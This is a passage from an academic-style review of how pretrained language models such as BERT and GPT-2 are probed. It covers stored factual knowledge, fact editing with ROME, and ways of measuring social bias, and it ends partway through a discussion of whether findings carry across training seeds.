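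The table shows how often the first choice was right. For Google-RE and T-REx, the supervised system extracts relations from text. Petroni and colleagues gave it Wikipedia sentences stating the facts and helped it match the names. For SQuAD, the supervised system answers questions by searching Wikipedia. BERT had no text to consult and no training for the task.

| Source | Most common answer for the relation (%) | Supervised system (%) | BERT base (%) | BERT large (%) |
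|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | – | 37.5 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

The T-REx average combines very different scores. BERT large scored 74.5% on the two one-to-one relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. It scored 24.3% on the 16 relations where subjects and objects can each have several partners, which is only about 2 points more than always giving the most common answer would score. On birth dates it scored 1.4%, slightly below that baseline.

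BERT large also did better when the object appeared often in its training text, but not when the subject did. A model that mostly guessed common answers would show the same pattern. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts.

### Negated and misleading questions

Ettinger had found that BERT ignored negation on a small set of simple items. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested negation on a larger set, inserting "not" or a similar word into LAMA's sentences to make 42,867 negated ones. BERT large completed both "Birds can ____" and "Birds cannot ____" with "fly", and gave it a higher probability in the negated version.

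Negating a question often left the model's first choice unchanged. This happened for 54% of questions about T-REx relations in which a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects, 45% for relations in which many subjects share an object, 31% for ConceptNet and 20% for places of birth.

These figures cover all questions, including those BERT got wrong. If BERT wrongly answers that someone was born in Rome and gives the same answer when the sentence is negated, then "was not born in Rome" is true, but it still counts as a failure to handle negation. The share of false negated statements must therefore be lower than the share of unchanged answers.

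Kassner and Schütze suspect that BERT handles negation badly because negated sentences are rare in its training text. They trained a new BERT on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It memorised about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but got only about 20% of new ones right, even though they followed the same patterns. Rarity is therefore probably not the whole explanation. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, the model classified all the new sentences correctly.

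In a second experiment, they put a misleading word before questions that BERT large had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ____", BERT answered "talk". The table shows how much accuracy fell from 100% on 7,034 T-REx questions about relations in which many subjects share an object.

| Inserted before the question | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| A random word | 22.1 |
| A correct answer to another question about the same relation | 48.3 |
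| A wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 41.2 |

Kassner and Schütze take these results as a sign that BERT matches patterns instead of recalling facts. But BERT had answered every one of these questions correctly before the extra word was added. In ordinary text, a word that has just occurred often occurs again, so repeating it is a good strategy for masked prediction. The experiment shows that the context easily overrides what BERT has stored, which would make it an unreliable knowledge base, but not that BERT had stored nothing.

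### Answers that a name gives away

BERT correctly predicts that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French. But it predicts Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, another French-speaking actor. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, concluded from such cases that BERT often predicts the answer from the form of a name. These predictions are usually right, so they raise BERT's score on LAMA.

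The researchers removed the questions where a name could help. One filter deleted every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ____". This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For the other filter, they asked BERT which language, city or country a first name or surname is common in, and deleted the original question if its right answer was among BERT's top three replies.

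On Google-RE and T-REx combined, the filters lowered BERT base's score from 29.2% to 20.2% and BERT large's from 30.6% to 23.0%. A control makes it unlikely that the remaining questions were just harder. Poerner and colleagues tested a version of BERT base that replaced the subject's name with a single vector learned from Wikipedia. This version had no access to the name's spelling, and the filters lowered its score only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

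However, the drop in BERT's score doesn't measure how many answers it guessed. BERT may well have learned that Jean Marais spoke French, and the filter would still have deleted the question. Its correct answer to that question is poor evidence of whether it knew the fact or guessed.

### One fact in several wordings

A database returns the same answer however a person phrases the request, provided the request reaches the same entry. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tests whether language models do this too. The team wrote and collected 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. For example, a model should complete "Homeland premiered on ____" and "Homeland originally aired on ____" with the same television channel. Annotators who checked the templates agreed in 95.5% of cases that the sentences were paraphrases.

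Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, right or wrong. If three of four wordings produce "Showtime" and the other produces "HBO", three of the six possible pairs agree, and consistency is 50%. Elazar and colleagues measured it on the 31 relations that allow only one answer per subject. They restricted models to the possible answers for each relation, which makes the task easier than LAMA, so the accuracies below aren't comparable with LAMA's.

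| Model | Correct with LAMA's wording (%) | Consistency (%) | Correct with every wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |

BERT large gave the right answer under every wording for 29.5% of these facts, about 6 points more than the baseline that always gives the same answer. Requiring every wording to succeed may be too strict a test of knowledge, because one clumsy wording is enough to rule out a fact. But even on facts that BERT large got right with at least one wording, two wordings produced the same answer only 65.2% of the time.

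Later work found the same weakness in other languages and newer models. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) covers 45 languages and reports that models are much less consistent outside English. Translation errors may explain part of this gap, since the templates were machine-translated and people reviewed the translations for only 11 of the languages.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examines how wording affects accuracy on multiple-choice tests. In models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about 12 to 13%. The study reports the same behaviour in larger frontier models.

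### Is a cloze score a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues argue that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows, because a model that fails with one template might succeed with another. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) supports this. It takes templates from sentences that mention both the subject and the object, and from automatic paraphrases of existing templates. Combining these templates improved accuracy by 8%. Elazar and colleagues also found that BERT large gave the right answer to at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, compared with 48.1% for LAMA's own wording.

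But some of that increase may be luck. If a model hasn't learned a fact but has a 10% chance of guessing it with each wording, nine independent attempts would give it a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of being right at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its guesses, so the effect would be smaller.

A cloze score is therefore a lower bound on how many right answers a model can produce with the best possible wording. The score can still exceed the number of facts the model has learned, because the model can get some answers right by guessing from names or giving common answers.

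Optimised prompts make this problem worse. Researchers can let an algorithm search for the words, or directly for the vectors, that make a model answer the most training facts correctly, instead of writing a template themselves. They then test the resulting prompt on other facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) repeat a warning from Zhong and colleagues (2021) that prompts built from such data can learn new facts instead of recalling facts from the model.

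A prompt can produce correct answers to questions it wasn't trained on by using patterns in its training facts. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in the training facts are native speakers of French, and that the proportion is similar in the test. A prompt that always makes the model answer "French" will score about 60%, even if the model knows nothing about these people. A more flexible prompt could also learn which kinds of names go with which languages.

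Probes can learn their task in the same way. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network, or from always giving the most common answer, helps in both cases. Hand-written templates avoid most of this risk because nobody fits them to the answers, but they may miss more of what the model has stored.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the output

A model might also store a fact that no reasonable question brings out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and measure it by comparing a model's output with a probe on its internal vectors.

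They don't judge a model by a single answer. For a question *q*, they collect plausible answers and form every pair of a correct answer *a* and a wrong answer *b*. Some scoring method *S* then gives each answer a number. The measure K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K(*q*; *S*) = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)) / (number of pairs)

Knowledge is complete if K is 1. An external score may use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal score may also use the model's vectors. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

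One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, scored six candidate answers.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
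| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model would most likely answer "BMW". Its probabilities order the pairs better when a prompt asks whether each answer is true, but "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tie. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. However, it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, so its ranking is less decisive than its perfect K suggests.

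Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They trained a linear probe on data that contained none of the test facts.

The probe had a higher K than all three external scores for every model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

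Ranking the right answer first among close alternatives is better evidence of stored facts than a probe's ability to label single statements as true or false. The ranking requires more specific information, and the probe might be detecting the model's uncertainty.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions with marked answers, while the external scores had no such training. Better prompts might also narrow the gap, just as better templates raise LAMA scores. The probe may also react to something unusual about answers that researchers add by hand. It would help to check how often it gives the top rank to a wrong answer that the model had never produced.

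Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### Tracing a fact through the network

A probe can show that information about a fact is present, but not which parts of the network retrieve it. Meng and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching, and compares three runs on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ____":

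1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the remaining layers run.

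The total effect of the noise is P(clean) − P(corrupted), where P is the probability of the right answer in that run. The effect of restoring one vector is P(restored) − P(corrupted). If the probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, restoring that vector recovers 0.4 of the 0.8 lost to the noise.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector for the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. This was a new finding because the subject comes earlier in the sentence, whereas vectors just before the answer would be expected to matter. At the same token, restoring the output of the small networks that follow attention in each layer recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the output of attention recovered 1.6.

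Meng and colleagues concluded that the small networks in the middle layers store facts. On their account, these networks receive a vector that identifies the subject and add information about it, and attention later carries that information to the end of the sentence. To test this, they developed ROME, which changes a stored fact by editing one weight matrix in one of these networks.

The method treats *W* as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key *k* is the vector that represents "Space Needle" inside the small network, averaged over several contexts. The researchers then search for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replace *W* with

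*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* describes the keys that usually occur in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change to other stored facts small.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one essentially every time with the original wording and 96.4% of the time with paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The edits work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in ____" doesn't change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is ____". The model seems to have at least two separate associations for what a database would store as one fact.

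### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. Both results were averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the best layer for editing an individual fact is also the layer where tracing finds the largest effect for that fact. If so, a fact that tracing finds mainly in layer 5 should be better to edit there than in layer 17.

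"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced where 652 facts seemed to be stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at several layers. Many facts appeared to lie outside the layers that editing methods normally change, yet the edits still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

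These percentages need some care, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. That left little room for improvement at the other layers, so no measure of location could have predicted much. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, with other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

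Many layers may store a given fact, and an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. If so, tracing would correctly show which vectors carry the fact when the model answers, but not which weights are best to change. A successful edit would also be weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited place, although researchers have often used edits as confirmation.

This limits the use of knowledge editing for safety, which Barez and colleagues list among the possible applications of research on model internals. Someone who wants to remove dangerous information can't assume that tracing will identify the right weights. Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only short English prompts and two models, the larger being GPT-J, so the relationship might differ in larger models or for other kinds of knowledge.

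## How are a pretrained model's social biases measured?

A language model can learn from its training text that "nurse" usually goes with "she", just as it learns where Dante was born. Researchers call a model socially biased when it ties a group of people to a stereotype, or when a system built on it works less well for that group. They measure bias in the model's vectors, in the probabilities it gives to sentences and in the decisions of finished systems, and these measurements often disagree.

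### Associations between vectors

The oldest of these tests, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is adapted from psychology's Implicit Association Test. In the original, people press buttons to sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are usually faster when flowers share a button with pleasant words than when insects do. WEAT, which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017, uses the similarity between context-free word vectors instead of reaction times.

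WEAT needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The association of one target word *w* is

*s*(*w*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

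and the effect size compares the two sets of targets:

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over all target words)

Suppose *s* is 0.2 for "rose", 0.1 for "tulip", −0.1 for "moth" and −0.2 for "wasp". The two averages are 0.15 and −0.15, the standard deviation is about 0.18, and *d* is about 1.6, where *d* cannot exceed 2. To check whether chance could explain the result, researchers repeatedly divide the target words into two random groups and count how often the difference is larger than the one observed.

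The same calculation measures a social bias when names replace the flowers and insects. Caliskan and colleagues found that European American names are closer to pleasant words than African American names are in commonly used word vectors. People show the same bias in the psychological test.

BERT's vectors depend on context, so May, Wang and colleagues (*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, 2019) put the words into sentences with little meaning of their own, such as "This is Katie" and "There is love". Their version, SEAT, reduces each sentence to one vector and applies the WEAT formula. The table compares the larger BERT with a simple average of context-free GloVe vectors. Asterisks mark effects that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

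| Association | GloVe, words | GloVe, sentences | BERT, words | BERT, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.50* | 1.56* | 0.22 | 0.62* |
| European/African American names with pleasant/unpleasant | 1.41* | 0.52* | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Male/female names with career/family | 1.81 | 1.74* | 0.21 | 0.08 |

BERT looks much less biased than GloVe, but this may be because the test misses associations that BERT has learned. People write more warmly about roses than about wasps, so BERT has very probably learned that association, yet the first row shows no significant sign of it in single words. The test could easily miss a racial bias as well.

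The results also depended on details that shouldn't matter. One test measures how men and women are associated with mathematics and the arts, and another replaces mathematics with science. The two should give similar results, and they did with GloVe sentences, where *p* was 0.00001 for both. With BERT, *p* was 0.00001 for one and 0.14 for the other. Another test measures whether men's names are closer than women's to words for competence. With BERT, the effect was −0.81 for single words, 0.39 in neutral sentences and 1.17 in sentences about engineers. None of these three effects was significant after the correction.

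May and colleagues suggest two explanations. The sentence frames may carry more meaning for the model than they appear to, or cosine may be a poor measure of similarity for such vectors. For BERT, they represented each sentence by the vector of the marker at its start. BERT was pretrained to use that vector to predict whether one passage follows another, a task that doesn't require sentences with similar meanings to have a high cosine. They conclude that SEAT can reveal a bias but can't show that a model has none.

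### Comparing pairs of sentences

Sentence-pair tests measure bias from the model's predictions rather than from cosine similarity. StereoSet, which Moin Nadeem and colleagues released in 2020, covers stereotypes about race, gender, religion and profession. Some items keep the group the same and change what the sentence says about it, as in "My mother is very overbearing" and "My mother is very accomplished". Others test which sentence the model predicts will follow another.

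*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe. Paid workers in the United States wrote sentences that express or violate a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied each one with an advantaged group instead. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, such as race, age and disability. About 85% express a stereotype and the rest violate one.

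One of their examples pairs "John ran into his old football friend" with "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". Comparing the probabilities of the whole sentences would be unfair, since "John" is probably the more common name in BERT's training text. The CrowS-Pairs score therefore leaves the names and pronouns visible and adds up the log probabilities of the words that both sentences share:

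score(*S*) = Σᵢ log P(*u*ᵢ | all the other words of *S*)

Here the *u*ᵢ are the shared words, and BERT predicts each one with only that word masked. The following probabilities are invented.

| Masked word | Probability in the "John" sentence | Probability in the "Shaniqua" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ran | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| into | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| old | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| football | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| friend | 0.30 | 0.30 |
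| Sum of natural logs | −8.56 | −9.72 |

The "John" sentence scores higher, mainly because of "football". If we count it as the more stereotypical sentence, this pair adds one to the total. The final result is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotypical sentence by any margin, so a model without these stereotypes should get 50%. This pair also changes race and gender together, so we can't tell which of them made "football" less likely.

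Nangia and colleagues tested the base version of BERT and the largest versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT, two of its successors.

| Test | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 2,106 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 68.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 60.5 | 64.1 | 67.0 |
| Race | 516 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| Gender | 262 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Religion | 105 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
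| Disability | 60 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 81.7 |

With 1,508 pairs, chance alone would rarely move a score more than 3 points from 50, so all three models clearly prefer the stereotypical sentences. Scores for the smaller categories are much less certain. BERT's 61.7 for disability means it preferred the stereotypical sentence in 37 of 60 pairs, which random choice could produce fairly often. Each column also describes a single trained copy of the model, and another copy might score differently.

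Nangia and colleagues suggest that models pick up more social bias as they learn more about language, since BERT was the weakest of the three models on most other tasks. RoBERTa's training data also included web pages that Reddit users had linked to. But a model that understands nothing would also score about 50, because it would not consistently favour either sentence. A low score can therefore mean that a model is fair or that it understands language poorly, which makes attempts to remove bias hard to judge. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2022 survey which found that some methods that improve scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also change how well the model predicts words.

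### Faults in the pairs

A score of this kind is useful only if its test sentences are well made. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues audited several sentence collections in 2021, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found many items that didn't clearly measure a stereotype. Because of the problems they found, the CrowS-Pairs project page now carries a warning that the data "may not be a good indicator" of social bias in language models.

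Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) found many faults in the collection when they translated it for *French CrowS-Pairs*. One pair reads "Women always get into situations" and "Men don't always get into situations". Only the second sentence contains "don't", which affects the probabilities of the words around it, so a model's preference between the two may have nothing to do with men or women. Another pair, in which Bob "was denied because he was poor" or "because he was white", compares a social class with a race. A model might prefer "poor" because lenders and landlords often turn people down for lack of money.

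They counted 64 pairs with a second change of meaning, like the one about situations, 64 that mixed two kinds of bias, and 22 with another unnecessary difference in wording. Together these are about 10% of the collection. The true share of doubtful items is probably higher, because this count covers only faults in how the two sentences match. When volunteers judged which kind of bias the translated sentences expressed, they answered "none" in 18% of 2,599 judgments. One such sentence, which says that Marie was scared of a spider and shrieked, fits a stereotype about women but could also just describe one person.

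Névéol and colleagues repaired the mismatched pairs, removed those that made sense only in American culture and added 210 pairs based on stereotypes that French volunteers submitted. BERT scored 61.3 on the resulting English set and RoBERTa 65.1. The repairs made little difference to the averages, so the preference for stereotypical sentences doesn't come from the faulty pairs alone. The repairs did not address the more basic objection that some sentences never expressed a stereotype.

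The new pairs also show how much a score depends on whose stereotypes the test contains. A multilingual version of BERT scored 50.2 on the pairs translated into French, which looks like no bias, but 57.1 on the new pairs, which were based on French stereotypes. There are 210 new pairs, so chance could explain some of this difference.

### Do the scores predict harm in use?

Most people who measure bias in a model want to know whether using it will lead to unfair treatment. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT scores can predict this. "Intrinsic" metrics are calculated from the model's vectors, and "application bias" is a difference in how well a finished system works for different groups.

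Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested for bias in two tasks, coreference resolution and hate speech detection. A coreference system must work out that "she" refers to the farmer in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". It is biased if it succeeds more often when the pronoun is "he". A hate speech detector may miss more abuse aimed at women than at men, or wrongly flag more harmless messages about one group than another. The researchers measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found).

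Each experiment went as follows:

1. Train context-free word vectors and measure their bias with WEAT.
2. Build a system on those vectors and measure the gap in its performance.
3. Change the vectors to make the bias weaker or stronger, and repeat both measurements.
4. Calculate the correlation between WEAT and the gap.

Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, no correlation held consistently across conditions. The clearest result was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec vectors, but fastText vectors showed none on the same task. In English hate speech detection, the two ways of changing the vectors gave opposite correlations for recall, which cancelled out when the results were combined. Gender bias in Spanish showed no positive correlation under any condition.

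The choice of word vectors could reverse the bias. Before any changes, the English hate speech system's precision was 10 points higher on messages about men than on messages about women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that if the measures don't agree for simple vectors, they are unlikely to agree for models with more layers. This is plausible, especially given how unstable SEAT is, but it remains an assumption because they did not test BERT.

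Two later studies suggest that part of the problem is a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests themselves. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or none for hate speech detection. Even for coreference, vectors with a WEAT score of zero led to a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

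*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also shows that the correlation between an internal measure of bias and bias in use can depend on the dataset. An earlier study had reported a strong correlation when both were measured on the same dataset. When the internal measure came from a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (*r*² = 0.025). An internal score may therefore predict bias in use when it covers the same words and situations as the application, but researchers have to test the application to confirm that it does.

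### Bias that survives its removal

Some methods for reducing bias use concept erasure. They find the direction that separates the vectors for "he" and "she" and remove it from all other word vectors. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that such methods mostly hide the bias.

Suppose a vector has two numbers, where the first encodes gender and the second encodes something correlated with gender, such as a person's occupation.

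| Word | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.8, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| receptionist | (−0.7, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| engineer | (0.6, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
| captain | (0.8, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |

Each word is now equally close to "he" and "she", so a test that compares the words with those two would find no bias. But "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "engineer". A system trained on these vectors can still group the stereotypically female occupations together, and it can relearn from its own data that they go with "she".

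Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect that such methods will improve WEAT scores without making applications fairer. They therefore chose methods that move whole groups of words instead, and checked that the neighbourhoods had changed. WEAT scores still didn't reliably predict bias in applications, so unchanged neighbourhoods can't be the only reason for the mismatch.

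### Tracing "he" and "she" through the network

None of these tests identifies which parts of a network produce a biased prediction. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) investigated this, mainly in GPT-2, using a method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect one through aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, the text corresponds to the drug, and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

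In their example, the model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The measure of bias is the ratio

*y* = P(he) / P(she) = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and *y* is about 13.1. Vig and colleagues define three effects of this change, each relative to the original ratio:

- The total effect is *y*(man) / *y*(nurse) − 1, here about 93.
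- The direct effect comes from changing the text to "man" while one component keeps the value it had for "nurse".
- The indirect effect comes from activation patching, which here leaves "nurse" in the text and gives only that component the value it has for "man".

If swapping one component raised *y* from 0.14 to 0.42, its indirect effect would be 0.42 / 0.14 − 1 = 2.

The experiments on individual neurons, the single numbers in the vectors, used 17 sentence frames and 169 occupations. In the small GPT-2, swapping about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as swapping all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the starting vectors and the first layer. Swapping all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3, whereas their separate effects added up to only 4.0.

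A large total effect doesn't by itself show bias, because "man" should make "he" more likely. If a model gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", but still made "he" 13.1 times as likely as "she" after "man", the total effect would still be about 12. Some of the neurons that carry the effect may just encode that a man is male. Many of these neurons are in the starting vectors, which is unsurprising because replacing a word's whole starting vector amounts to replacing the word.

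The experiment on attention heads avoids this problem. It uses sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she ____", which can continue with "was caring" ("she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" ("she" is the farmer). The measure *y* is P(was screaming) / P(was caring), and the change is from "she" to "he". If *y* didn't depend on the pronoun's gender, the total effect would be zero. The table gives the averages.

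| Model | Weights (millions) | Occupations and "man" or "woman" | "She" and "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 117 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 112.3 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 116.0 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 96.9 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 225.2 | 1.05 |

Training evidently produces the effect, which is mostly larger in larger models. But the figures in the last column overestimate the effect for ordinary sentences, because Vig and colleagues left out the examples where it was negative and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. Without this filter, the small GPT-2's effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

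In the small GPT-2, swapping the attention weights of 10 of its 144 heads matched the effect of swapping them all. The six heads that contributed most were all in layers 4 and 5. One of the strongest heads directs attention from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, another to the words just after that person, and a third to the other person. Unlike the neurons, the heads worked largely independently, so the sum of their separate effects was close to their combined effect. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, which makes it easier for a few strong heads to match the total.

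The results for BERT were less clear, because the effects were concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the two-word continuations but not under another. Vig and colleagues suspect that the scoring is the problem, since a masked model doesn't directly give the probability of several words in a row. We therefore can't assume that a small set of heads carries gender bias in BERT as it does in GPT-2.

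### Rejecting a stereotype and still using it

Developers train current chatbots to avoid offensive answers, so asking a chatbot whether it agrees with a stereotype reveals little about how it will treat people. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested models with pairs of texts that had similar content, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. Neither text mentioned race. The models described the writers of the texts in African American English more negatively and matched them with less prestigious jobs. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved the direct answers without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

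Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test into a written task for chatbots. They gave a model two names or groups and asked it to assign each word in a list to one of them. In another test, they asked it to choose which of two people should get a particular role. Models that looked unbiased on standard tests still paired words with groups in stereotypical ways, and their choices between people often followed the same stereotypes.

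These tests need no access to a model's vectors, so researchers can use them on commercial systems. But a test that makes a model assign every word to one of two names doesn't allow the answer that the names are irrelevant. Assigning "physics" to a man's name may only reflect knowledge that most physicists are men. Tests in which a model chooses between people give better evidence of possible harm, because using that knowledge to choose between two equally good candidates would be discrimination.

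Researchers disagree about whether the associations predict such decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* finds that associations with social status do not reliably do so, and reports that the field increasingly treats bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements". On this view, a single bias score for a model makes little sense. An employer who wants to know whether a chatbot ranks applicants fairly would have to test the ranking itself, for example with applications that differ only in name or dialect.

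## Do findings about one trained model hold for others?

Most published results about BERT come from a few sets of weights that researchers downloaded. Running the same training program with a different random seed would produce different weights, because the seed, a number that is usually chosen arbitrarily, determines the starting weights and the order of the training text. A study of one released model therefore can't show by itself which of its traits would appear in others trained the same way.

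Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the artifact, one particular set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it. A company that has built a product on Google's BERT needs to know about the artifact, while the claim that masked prediction teaches a network grammar is about the procedure. Sellam and colleagues imagine a researcher who measures a gender bias of 0.35 in one BERT and lowers it to 0.25 with a treatment. She then trains a new BERT with the treatment from the start and measures 0.30. Starting earlier may have made the treatment less effective, or the new BERT may have turned out more biased. She can't tell which without knowing how much bias normally varies among such models.

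### A hundred fine-tunings of one BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, the collection of inference pairs, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. They tested every copy on ordinary items and on HANS, whose items separate real inference from shortcuts such as word overlap. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The shortcut gives the wrong answer in every row except the first.

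| Items | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI items | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Word overlap, all five kinds | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
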